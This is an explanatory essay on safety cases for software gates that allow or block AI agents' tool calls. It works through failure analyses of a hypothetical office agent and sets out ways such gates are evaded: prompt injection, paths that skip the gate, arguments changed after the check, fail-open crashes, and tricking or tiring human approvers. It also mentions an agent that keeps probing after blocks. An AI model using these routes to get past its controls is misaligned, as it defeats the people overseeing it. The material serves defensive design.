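# Safety cases built failure by failure for software that controls AI actions, and what tests and proofs show

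## Safety cases, gates and the meaning of "test proof"

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and aircraft, and since 2024 AI developers and government institutes have taken up the idea. A safety case is well suited to a gate, which is software that allows or refuses each action an AI system proposes, before anything carries it out. To argue that a gate is safe enough, its builders can list the ways it could fail or be attacked, name a mechanism in the design that guards against each one, and attach a test result to each mechanism. Some people call those test results "proof", though most are weaker evidence than that word implies.

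### The parts of a safety case and where they come from

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Safety engineers often word the objective as a claim and call the scope the context. Suppose the claim is that a gate never lets a confidential file leave the firm by mail. The evidence might be a log of tests. The argument is the reasoning for why that log supports the claim, and the context is the mail system, tools and software version to which the case applies.

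Two points in their account are important for gates. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The top claim must also be about an outcome. "We tested the gate with the best available techniques" describes only a process, as does a table of passed tests on its own.

Safety cases developed in British heavy industry. Buhl and colleagues write that assurance had mostly meant following design rules for the product, and that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made critics doubt that following rules pushed developers to assess the whole system. The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to 1965, and *Regulatory reform*, a short history by the consultancy Risktec, traces the concept to the Nuclear Installations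 Act of that year. Risktec says it took the accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976 to spread the practice to other major hazards. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reports that the first was for regulation to require operators to submit a safety case for each offshore installation.

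Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, is recent. Feakins and colleagues cite papers by Buhl and colleagues and by Clymer and colleagues as the early work. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included them in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", which it says are difficult because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

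Much of this work concerns whether the model is capable of serious harm or inclined to it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) instead propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that guard it, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured. They argue that very high confidence in a component requires a thorough understanding of its internal design as well as testing, and they consider that understanding infeasible for machine-learned components at present. They acknowledge that a guard may itself need machine learning, as in a self-driving car, where it has to recognise other vehicles. Checking actions is easier for a gate in office software, because the actions arrive as structured text, but the gate still relies on labels that somebody else supplied, such as the one that marks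 a file as confidential.

### What a gate does with a tool call

Here, an AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Other software runs the tool. The gate acts after the model makes the request and before the tool runs. Security texts call such a component a reference monitor.

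*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the cycle exactly. Let $s_k$ be the recorded state before the $k$-th call and $t_k$ the call itself. The gate suspends the call and computes the state that would follow, $s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$. It then applies a policy $\Pi$, a function that returns Allow or Block for that state. On Allow, the tool runs and the new state becomes the current one. On Block, the gate discards the projected state, keeps $s_k$, and returns a structured message so that the agent can try something else. In a worked case in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a monitor of this type stops an email before it goes out. Some designs add a third verdict, such as *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), which uses allow, deny and require review.

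Consider an office agent that can read files, delete files and send mail. Its gate has three rules:

1. No mail to an outside address after the agent has read a confidential file.
2. At most one mail per task.
3. No deletion without an approval that names that exact file.

Suppose the agent has read a salary list marked confidential and now proposes an email to an outside accountant. The recorded state holds one confidential read and no emails. The call would add an outside email after that read, so the policy returns Block and the email isn't sent. A false block occurs when the gate refuses a legitimate action, such as the agent's first email of the task to a colleague inside the firm, perhaps because the gate misread the address.

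The gate needs different information to check each rule. For the first, it has to keep a record of what the agent has read, and the order matters because an outside email sent before the confidential read doesn't break the rule. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the more general point that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. They add that checks relating one call to another work only for calls the monitor observes. For the second rule, the gate needs a counter and an agreed point at which one task ends and the next begins. For the third, it has to match an approval with an argument of the call. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) applies a stricter version, in which each confirmation carries a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the complete call, so changing any argument voids the confirmation.

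The safety case for this gate concerns the gate, not the AI model's intentions. It makes no claim about whether the model proposed the mail to the accountant because it misunderstood, because it followed instructions that someone planted in a document, or because it had a purpose of its own. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a policy language and a checking core for agents, sets the same goal: to block calls that violate the installed policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The argument therefore needs no theory of the model's mind, but it covers only the rules as written. The office agent could mail the salary list to a colleague who should not see it and still break none of the three rules. *Agenra* notes that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from the policy.

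### Anderson's three requirements

The reference monitor is about half a century older than the office agent. A panel working for the US Air Force studied how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it.

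The mechanism must always be invoked. Anderson reasoned that if the check lapses for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements themselves. For agents, meeting this requirement depends mostly on where the gate sits. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the layer that dispatches tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares, so it places its own monitor lower down, at the machine's input and output. In the office, a file-reading tool that could also open a network connection could send out confidential text without making a mail call.

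Anderson next requires that the mechanism be protected from tampering, because its checks are useless if anyone can alter it. *Agenra* applies this by letting the agent request actions but not change the policy or issue approvals. The office agent, for example, has a tool that deletes files, so the gate's rules, the record of past reads and the store of approvals must all be kept where that tool cannot reach them.

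The mechanism must also be small enough to check. Anderson's first volume requires analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". The second, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), refers in one place to testing, exhaustive if necessary, and in another treats the requirement as equivalent to being capable of proof. Complete checking is partly realistic for the office gate. Leaving approvals aside, the record behind the first two rules has only four possible states within a task, depending on whether a confidential file has been read and whether mail has been sent. A tester can try every type of call in all four. But addresses and file names vary endlessly, and the code that interprets them needs checking too.

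Anderson's own example of failure shows how the requirements conflict. On a Honeywell machine of the period, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program read and wrote data by calling the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always apply. If the operating system is itself counted as the mechanism, then the mechanism runs to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Counting a large tool library or a second language model as part of an agent's gate raises the same problem.

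Anderson also said that the principles assume that the system has correctly identified its users, that locks and procedures protect the equipment, and that the hardware works. In a safety case, assumptions like these belong in the context.

### From hazards to rows

Bloomfield and Rushby use "hazard" to mean a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. For the firm that runs the office agent, confidential text that outsiders could reach is a hazard. A failure occurs when a system departs from its specified or expected behaviour. The cause of a failure is a fault, such as a programming mistake. A fault often leads to a failure through an error, which is a wrong value in the system's internal state. A failure mode is the particular way a component fails. For example, the gate's record of past reads might come back empty after a restart.

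An attack is a deliberate attempt to bring about a forbidden result. Anderson judged that the systems of his day gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate attempts to penetrate them. A mechanism can work well against accidents but badly against attacks, because attackers look for weak spots.

A failure vector is one listed way the gate could let a forbidden action through, by fault or by attack. The lost record is a failure vector whether a power cut or a person wiped it. A gate that crashes and then refuses everything has failed, but the crash is not a failure vector because the gate let nothing through. Planted text that induces the agent to propose a forbidden email is an attack on the agent, and it becomes a failure vector for the gate only if the resulting call has some way to get past the gate.

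Each line of the analysis, or row, puts a failure vector next to the mechanism against it and the evidence that the mechanism works. One row for each of the office agent's rules might look like this:

| Failure vector | Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The gate restarts during a task and loses its record that the agent read a confidential file | The gate saves the record in protected storage before it releases the file's contents, and refuses outside mail if it finds no record | Test: read a confidential file, restart the gate, propose an outside mail. Pass if no mail leaves |
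| Two mail calls arrive together and both pass while the count still stands at zero | The gate handles calls one at a time and raises the count before it releases a mail | Test: propose two mails at once, many times over. Pass if no more than one leaves in each task |
| The approved file name has come to point to a different file by the time of deletion | The gate identifies the stored file before it decides, and checks again at the moment of deletion | Test: replace the file after approval. Pass if the replacement survives |

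The last two mechanisms resemble ones in two systems that Zhou and Zhang describe, Bounded Agents and ZTAC. The guarantee Bounded Agents gives about combinations of actions assumes that it admits calls one at a time. ZTAC identifies the target object before deciding, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) comes close to this layout. It lists seven threats, proposes a suite of attacks for each, and measures a system's defence by the fraction of attacks it stops. It suggests starting with the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. It separately measures how completely the system mediates actions, which matters because a gate can stop every attack in a collection and still leave a channel that none of those attacks used.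 Rows would also show whether a score of 95 per cent reflects scattered misses or one mechanism that does not work at all, which the fraction alone does not.

### Tests, specifications and proofs

A specification states exactly what the software must or must not do. The office agent's first rule needs to be more exact to serve as one. One version is: for every sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that the gate allows within one task, and for every $i < j$, if $a_i$ reads a confidential file, then $a_j$ is not a mail to an outside address. This version applies only within a single task, so it doesn't stop the agent from reading a confidential file in a morning task and mailing an outside address in an afternoon one, which the firm may or may not have wanted.

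A test runs the software on a chosen case and compares what happens with a rule for what counts as a pass. Testers call this rule the test oracle. In the table, each sentence that begins "Pass if" is an oracle.

"Test proof" is a loose phrase for a recorded test result offered as evidence. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) use "proof" in this loose sense in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, where they ask for "verifiable proof" that good actions happened and give test runs, log captures and file diffs (line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after) as examples. Such records can be good evidence, but each covers only the cases somebody ran. A formal proof is a derivation, usually machine-checked, that a model of the software meets its specification in every case the model covers. For the specification above, that could mean every possible sequence of calls, of any length. *A Structured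 Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) puts empirical evidence and formal methods in separate families. If a row says only "proved", readers can't tell which of the two supports it.

The Air Force had used "tiger teams" of friendly attackers, and Anderson held that when such a team fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown. That verdict fits a team looking for any flaw in a huge operating system, where the result depends heavily on who is on the team. It seems too harsh for a test of whether one small gate keeps its record through a restart, because that question is much narrower and a test can settle more of it. For Anderson, certification required a proof that the model is secure and then a demonstration that the system as built corresponds to the model. Both requirements still apply to *Agenra*. Its checking core, written in the proof language Lean,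 has machine-checked proofs, but they don't cover the Python code that translates policies for the core.

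## How the list of failure vectors is drawn up

Each of the three rows so far began with one of the office agent's rules and a guess at how that rule might fail. Guessing can miss whole classes of failure, and a vector that nobody writes down gets no mechanism and no test. Engineers therefore draw up such lists with systematic methods. One of the oldest is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military set out in a 1949 procedure and which aircraft makers, carmakers and hospitals later adopted. An FMEA team goes through a system piece by piece and works out how each piece could fail and what would follow.

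### FMEA on the office gate

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) divide failure mode and effects analysis into five steps. The organisers choose a topic and assemble a team from different disciplines. The team draws the process as a flowchart and identifies possible failures with their causes and effects. It then scores each failure and recommends actions.

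For the office gate, the topic is everything that happens between the agent's proposal of a call and the moment when the gate has recorded the result. The team might consist of the gate's programmer, the administrator of the mail system, a security tester, and someone from payroll who knows which files are confidential. Their flowchart shows the gate intercepting the call, looking up the labels and records that bear on it, applying the policy, returning a verdict, handing an allowed call to the tool and updating its record. At each step the team writes down what should happen and then the ways in which it might not. Six of the failure vectors on the resulting list might look like this:

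| Failure vector | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An action takes a path that does not pass the gate | The file-reading tool can open a network connection by itself | Confidential text leaves the firm and no rule applies |
| 2. The gate crashes or times out, and the tool runs anyway | The software that runs the tools treats a missing verdict as Allow | All three rules lapse until the gate is back |
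| 3. The arguments change between check and execution | The gate checks the name of a mailing list, and someone adds an outside address to the list before the mail goes out | Mail reaches an address that the gate never checked |
| 4. The mail counter is wrong after a tool error | The mail goes out but the server's reply gets lost, so the gate records a failure and does not count it | The agent tries again and sends a second mail |
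| 5. A copied file has lost its confidential label | A colleague saved the salary list under a new name, and the copy has no label | The gate records no confidential read and allows outside mail |
| 6. The policy lacks a rule that the task needs | Nobody wrote a rule about mail between colleagues | The salary list goes to a colleague who should not see it |

The unlabelled copy and the missing rule are easy to overlook because no part of the gate breaks. The gate correctly reads the copy as unlabelled and applies the policy as written. A team that considered only how each part could fail might ask whether the policy file could become corrupted, decide that it probably couldn't, and look no further. It would be more likely to find both problems if it started from the gate's purpose, keeping confidential files from people who should not have them.

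The top claim of the safety case determines whether the missing rule belongs on the list. If the claim is only that the gate enforces its three rules, a fourth rule that nobody wrote is outside it, and the context of the case must include a statement that somebody else has judged the rules sufficient. The missing rule does belong on the list as a failure vector if the claim is that confidential files stay with the people entitled to see them.

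An FMEA takes a lot of staff time. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study of hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight analyses. They dropped seven of the others because the participants had no time. A team can also finish its list but leave entries unexamined, as happened in the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft.

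### The risk priority number

To decide what to deal with first, an FMEA team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how likely it is) and for detection. A high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure. The product of the scores is the risk priority number, or RPN:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

Suppose the team gives the crash a severity of 10 because all three rules lapse, an occurrence of 2 because the gate rarely crashes, and a detection score of 2 because an alarm sounds within seconds. The RPN is $10 \times 2 \times 2 = 40$. The team scores the wrong mail counter 4 on all three, for an RPN of $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$. If it works down the list in order, it will deal with a duplicate email before a failure that switches off the whole gate. The low detection score makes the ranking worse, because an alarm that sounds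 a few seconds after a confidential email has gone is too late to stop it.

The fault behind this example is mathematical. The scores are ordinal, meaning they record only an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Suppose instead that each step up a scale doubles the value, so that 1, 2, 3, 4 become 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 becomes 512. The order on each scale is unchanged, but the crash now comes to $512 \times 2 \times 2 = 2048$ and the counter to $8 \times 8 \times 8 = 512$, so the ranking has reversed. Both sets of numbers represent the team's judgements equally well.

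Shebl and colleagues summarise further problems that the engineer Bowles identified. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can be products of the severity, occurrence and detection scores. Severity 3, occurrence 8 and detection 8 give 192, as do severity 8, occurrence 3 and detection 8, but raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product and 24 to the second.

People also disagree about the scores that are multiplied to give the RPN. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British centre separately scored 34 failure modes in lung radiotherapy before they met. For 17 of these, their scores on at least one scale varied by more than five points. Shebl and colleagues compared hospital teams' scores with the hospitals' own incident reports and found no significant correlation for either severity or probability, though they had only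 13 incidents to compare. The car industry's joint handbook of 2019 replaced the RPN with an "action priority", which puts severity first. That would also suit a gate, because a single forbidden action may be irreversible.

### Occurrence when an attacker chooses the failure

An occurrence score assumes that failures arrive at some rate of their own, as they do when a part wears out. An attacker picks the failure and the moment. Suppose that the arguments of a call are open to change for so short a time that an accident alters one call in 10,000. A team would reasonably call that remote. But an attacker who can make 50,000 attempts will succeed at least once with probability

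$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{50\,000} \approx 0.993$$

and one who can tell when the gap opens will need far fewer attempts. Something similar can happen with no attacker at all. An agent that tries another route after every Block is also searching for a way through, whatever the reason for its persistence.

Past frequency is also a poor guide because it depends on how hard people have defended against a failure. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks prompt injection first on its list of security risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection is the use of input text to change a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not make the top ten on raw incident counts.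 OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so few successful attacks reach the public databases.

Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes made up 75 per cent of the ranking and data from 6,639 incidents the other 25 per cent. Effective defences could plausibly explain why a highly ranked threat has few recorded incidents, but the incident data cannot confirm this, because a threat that defenders overrated would also leave few incidents. For the firm with the office agent, a low count of past attacks is no reason to remove a defence that may have kept the count low.

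For any vector an attacker could cause, it is useful to record what the attacker would need. Changing the arguments of a call might require permission to edit the firm's mailing lists, whereas anyone who can send the firm a document may be able to insert text that the agent will read. Some engineers have extended FMEA in this direction. In *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, Torkildson and Glomsrud (2018) try three methods on an autonomous boat, including one such extension called failure mode, vulnerabilities and effect analysis.

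### HAZOP guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, gives the team a fixed set of words to apply to each part of the design. The team first states what the part is meant to do, for example that the mail tool receives exactly the call that the gate checked. It then uses the words to generate departures from that intention.

"As well as" suggests that the mail might have extra recipients in a copy field that the gate does not check. "Part of" suggests that the gate might check only the start of a long address list. "Other than" might lead the team to realise that the gate and the mail tool could interpret the same address differently, so that the gate treats it as internal and the tool sends the mail outside. "Reverse", applied to approvals, suggests that the gate might still accept an approval after a manager has withdrawn it.

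None of these is among the six rows. A good FMEA team could have thought of them, but the guide words make it harder to stop at the failures that come to mind first. The method depends on a clear statement of what each part is meant to do, which a written specification can usually provide for a small gate.

### Unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with control. The analysts draw a diagram of controllers, the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. Here the gate is a controller, its actions are Allow and Block, and its feedback consists of file labels, its own records and the replies from the tools. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

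- The controller fails to provide an action that safety requires. The gate does not block an outside mail that follows a confidential read.
- The controller provides an action that creates a hazard. The gate allows a deletion on the strength of an approval that a manager gave for an earlier version of the file.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The gate allows a mail while a confidential read is still in progress and not yet on record.
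- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. An approval stays valid after the deletion, and the agent uses it again on a new file with the same name.

For each unsafe action, the analysts then look for scenarios that could produce it. Often the controller works properly but has wrong information about the world. The unlabelled copy of the salary list is such a case, so an STPA team would find it without assuming that anything broke.

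Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply STPA and two related methods to a larger system, a generic AI developer that uses a coding agent on its own software. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes, in time to prevent serious harm. They decide against FMEA because it catalogues failures of individual components and is less suited to risks from how components interact, and against HAZOP because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent and does not allow for an adversary.

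One unsafe control action in the analysis is a stop command that reaches an AI system after it has produced the harmful output. This can happen even if nothing is broken, because the signal waited in a queue or the organisation's decision procedure took too long.

Their second method, systems-theoretic early concept analysis, looks for gaps in a system's stated plan of operation. The researchers pieced this plan together from developers' published safety frameworks and from regulation. They found that these public documents describe four enforcement controls in some detail, including access control and lists of permitted commands, but do not say who writes and maintains the policy that each one enforces. If nobody is responsible for a policy, nobody is likely to notice that it lacks a rule, as in the office gate example.

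The third, the functional resonance analysis method, is used to find harm that builds up through ordinary variation in how people and systems work. Carlucci and colleagues describe permission exceptions that accumulate, monitoring rules that staff remove because they never fire, and review requirements that stay the same while the volume of code grows. Each adjustment is reasonable at the time, but they all respond to the same pressures and loosen the controls together, so a problem that one safeguard misses may get past the others too. An FMEA of the office gate would have trouble capturing this, because there is no moment when something fails.

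These findings are candidates for a list. The researchers worked from public documents, had no operational data to confirm that the patterns occur, and used language models to generate some of the scenarios. They say other analysts would plausibly identify different hazards from the same sources. They decline to rank the hazards because estimates of severity and likelihood would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They rejected FMEA on principle and did not run it alongside the other methods, so their work cannot show how many of the hazards an FMEA team would have found.

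### Attack trees and STRIDE

An attack tree starts at the top with the attacker's goal, such as "the salary list reaches an outside address". This happens if the text leaves by a path that does not pass the gate, or if the gate allows the mail. The gate allows the mail if the file has no label, the record of the read is missing, or the gate mistakes an outside address for an internal one. The analyst continues down each branch until it ends in something an attacker could attempt.

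Some branches of the tree require several conditions at once. For example, a crash helps the attacker only if the software that runs the tools also treats a missing verdict as permission. Analysts using FMEA by convention consider one failure at a time and assume everything else works, so they can overlook pairs of failures that do harm only together. A tree shows such pairs as AND branches.

The analyst can also use the tree to replace the occurrence score, by estimating how much money, time or access each step would require of an attacker. If any one of several branches is enough, the attacker needs only what the least demanding branch requires; if all are necessary, the attacker needs the sum. If the easiest way to get the salary list out is to find an unlabelled copy, making the gate ten times harder to crash does not make the attack any harder. The estimates are still guesses, but an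 attacker cannot simply choose to change what a step requires.

STRIDE, a checklist that originated at Microsoft, stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the office gate, spoofing would be an approval from someone posing as the manager, and tampering would be a change to the record of past reads. Denial of service would be a flood of calls that makes the gate time out, which adds a deliberate cause to the crash row. Elevation of privilege would be an agent gaining the right to edit the policy.

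Repudiation (someone can later deny having given an approval) and information disclosure don't let any calls through by themselves, but they can still matter. For example, the gate returns a message with each Block, and a very detailed message would help an attacker work out which calls the gate doesn't check.

### Published lists for AI agents

A team can also start from lists that other people have compiled. For AI agents the best known is OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, whose 2026 edition came out in December 2025. OWASP drew on more than 100 experts to produce it. The categories are:

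1. agent goal hijack
2. tool misuse
3. identity and privilege abuse
4. supply-chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announce the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They say that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they name an incident for six of them.

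The list covers risks to agents, so a gate's builders have to work out which entries could get a forbidden call past the gate. The categories also overlap. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP connects prompt injection with six of the ten, so the entries do not represent ten separate causes. The same article describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let an attacker change the agent's environment so that pre-approved commands ran the attacker's code. This suggests another row for the office gate, in which the call is the same one the gate checked but its effect has changed.

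Microsoft's list is more closely connected to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The company's AI red team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025, based on an FMEA of current and expected agent designs. A second version followed in June 2026. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) says that a year of attacks on deployed systems had confirmed some of the original predictions, falsified others and turned up failures nobody had anticipated.

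The update adds seven categories. One is the compromise of components an agent uses, such as tool descriptions. Another is session context contamination, in which an attacker biases later steps by introducing material early in a session, without any single step triggering a control. Some of the seven reflect changes in the technology rather than oversights in the original analysis. Agents that operate a screen had moved from research into commercial use, and a common protocol for connecting tools had spread. Even so, the expert team's list was out of date in little more than a year.

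Microsoft's red team found that bypassing human approval was the failure it could exploit most consistently. Sometimes people received so many requests that they stopped reading them properly. In other cases the attackers built up to a harmful result through small steps, none of which clearly called for review. None of the six rows for the office gate covers this, although the gate's third rule depends entirely on a person's approval. The list should include a row in which the manager approves the wrong deletion because the request described it misleadingly.

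### How much the lists leave out

The best evidence on completeness comes from studies in which separate teams analysed the same thing. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups' analyses of a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One spent two hours on a structured what-if technique, in which facilitators asked what would happen if each step went wrong. The other spent six hours on a version of FMEA for healthcare. Both groups had the same facilitators and used the same diagram of the service's tasks.

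The what-if group identified 61 risks, and the group using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) identified 72. Of the 61, the FMEA list fully matched 17, partly matched 11 and did not contain the other 33. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further, and the what-if list fully matched none of those 12. Either list alone would have looked thorough to someone who had not seen the other. The groups differed in both method and members, so the study can't show which difference mattered more. The participants were also new to the methods, and the FMEA was shorter than is usually recommended.

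The problems both groups missed are more worrying. Both lists largely left out communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, which earlier incident investigations had identified as a key problem. This was because the shared diagram covered only the steps under the service's own control. Neither group mentioned handling needles safely, although the clinic takes blood samples. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the format.

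Shebl and colleagues found a similar gap. Two hospital teams carried out separate FMEAs on the use of the same two antibiotics. The hospitals had recorded 22 relevant incidents over three years, and nine were of kinds the teams had not listed. Seven of the nine were omitted doses, the failure staff reported most often.

Engineering comparisons have produced closer agreement. Sulaman and colleagues compared their FMEA of a car's forward collision avoidance system with an earlier STPA of it and judged the results similar. Kim reports in lecture slides that the Japanese space agency's trial of STPA on an unmanned spacecraft found everything in the existing fault tree analysis, plus further scenarios involving design flaws and software errors. (A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, much as an attack tree does from a goal.) Teikari, reviewing methods for nuclear plant control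 systems, likewise writes that in some systems STPA has found faults that traditional methods missed. A gate has fewer parts and clearer boundaries than a clinic, so two teams would probably agree about its failures more often than the London groups did. But agreement between two lists does not show that either is complete, as the omitted doses demonstrate.

### Estimating what nobody has found

The overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from the counting of wild animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later sees what share of a second catch carries the mark. Here one team finds $n_1$ vectors, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are common to both. If the teams work independently and every vector is equally easy to find, the share of the second team's vectors that the first also found, $m/n_2$,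 should be close to the first team's share of all vectors, $n_1/N$. Rearranging gives

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two teams analyse the office gate. One finds 12 vectors, the other finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The estimated total is $12 \times 10 / 8 = 15$ vectors. Together the teams have found $12 + 10 - 8 = 14$, so by this estimate one is undiscovered. With numbers this small, a slight change in the overlap can change the estimate a lot. If the teams had shared six vectors, the estimate would have been 20, with 16 found.

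Potts and colleagues applied a refinement of this formula, the Chapman method, to the clinic. They counted each partial match as half a match and estimated that there were about 190 risks, of which the two groups had found roughly 110 between them. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same risk. Treating partial matches as full ones would reduce it to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to nearly 260. Teams that use the formula should therefore agree beforehand how to decide whether two entries describe the same vector.

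A more serious problem is that the teams are seldom independent. Suppose the office gate has 25 failure vectors, but both teams work from a diagram that shows only tool calls. Ten of the vectors, including the network connection that the file-reading tool can open, lie outside the diagram, so neither team can find them. Among the other 15, the teams find 12 and 10, with eight in common, as before. The formula again gives 15, because it estimates only the number of vectors that are visible from the diagram.

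The general relation is simple. Let $a_i$ be the chance that the first team finds vector $i$ and $b_i$ the chance that the second does, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ over all $N$ vectors. If the teams do not confer, the expected overlap is $N(\bar a \bar b + \operatorname{cov}(a,b))$, so the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\hat N \approx N \cdot \frac{\bar a \bar b}{\bar a \bar b + \operatorname{cov}(a,b)}$$

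The covariance is positive whenever vectors that are hard for one team to find are also hard for the other, and the estimate is then too low. Shared diagrams, training and published lists all have this effect. Sending the teams to look in different places can make the covariance negative and the estimate too high. For example, one team might start from the gate's design documents and the other from a record of every connection that the agent's machine actually opened. Overestimating is the safer error, and the two lists together will probably be longer as well.

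## How each failure vector is matched with a mechanism

Writing the name of a mechanism next to a failure vector does little to explain how the mechanism handles that failure. For example, listing "label check" next to the unlabelled copy of the salary list leaves out what the gate does with a file that has no label.

### What a match must state

A match is specific enough to test when it states the property the mechanism enforces, the point at which it acts, and what happens when the mechanism itself fails. For the office gate's six failure vectors, the matches might look like this:

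| Failure vector | Mechanism and where it acts | Property it enforces | If the mechanism fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An action takes a path that does not pass the gate | The operating system refuses every network connection from the agent's machine except the gate's own | Nothing leaves the machine except through the gate | The machine has no network connection |
| 2. The gate crashes and the tool runs anyway | The software that runs the tools demands an Allow for that exact call | No tool runs without an Allow | Nothing runs |
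| 3. The arguments change between check and execution | The gate replaces the mailing list with the addresses on it and hands those to the mail tool | Mail goes only to addresses the gate has checked | The gate cannot read the list, so it refuses the mail |
| 4. The mail counter is wrong after a tool error | The gate raises the count before it releases a mail, and lowers it only on proof that the mail failed | At most one mail leaves in each task | The count stays at one, and the agent may get no second try |
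| 5. A copied file has lost its confidential label | The gate treats a file with no label as confidential when the agent opens it | No outside mail follows the reading of an unlabelled file | A wrong label, unlike a missing one, passes unnoticed |
| 6. The policy lacks a rule that the task needs | The gate refuses any call that no rule permits | Only calls the firm has expressly permitted go ahead | A permission that is too broad lets the call through |

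A failure in any of the first four rows stops work, so somebody will complain. The mechanisms in the last two rows can fail without anyone noticing. The gate treats a salary list labelled "public" as public, and a rule that permits all mail between colleagues also permits mail the firm would have wanted to stop. No gate setting makes these failures safe, so these two rows also need a safeguard outside the gate, such as a regular search for mislabelled files.

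Where a mechanism enforces a rule determines what information it has. The mail server can check the final recipients, after anyone has edited the mailing list, but it has no record of what the agent has read. The gate has that record but checks the recipients earlier. The monitor in *Kairos* sits below the tool calls, so it observes file operations and network requests but not the names and arguments of tools. It can therefore enforce only some of the rules that a gate for tool calls can.

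### Refusing and allowing by default

When a mechanism breaks, it fails closed if the action is blocked and fails open if the action goes ahead. Designers separately choose what a working gate does with a call that no rule covers.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a set of small checks on an airline booking agent. The gate allows any call that no check rejects. If a check crashes, the software logs the error and lets the call through, so that a bug in a check cannot block legitimate work. This is reasonable in a study of how many tasks an agent completes, but in a safety case it would make every input that can crash a check a failure vector, and attackers could search for such inputs. *Kairos*, by contrast, uses an AI model for some of its decisions and treats an action as refused if the call to that model fails or the software cannot parse the model's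 answer.

Whether failing closed is safe depends on what the agent controls. For the office agent it delays mail, but for an agent that runs cooling pumps, refusing the call that restarts a pump could cause the accident. The row for that agent would have to name a safe state for the plant.

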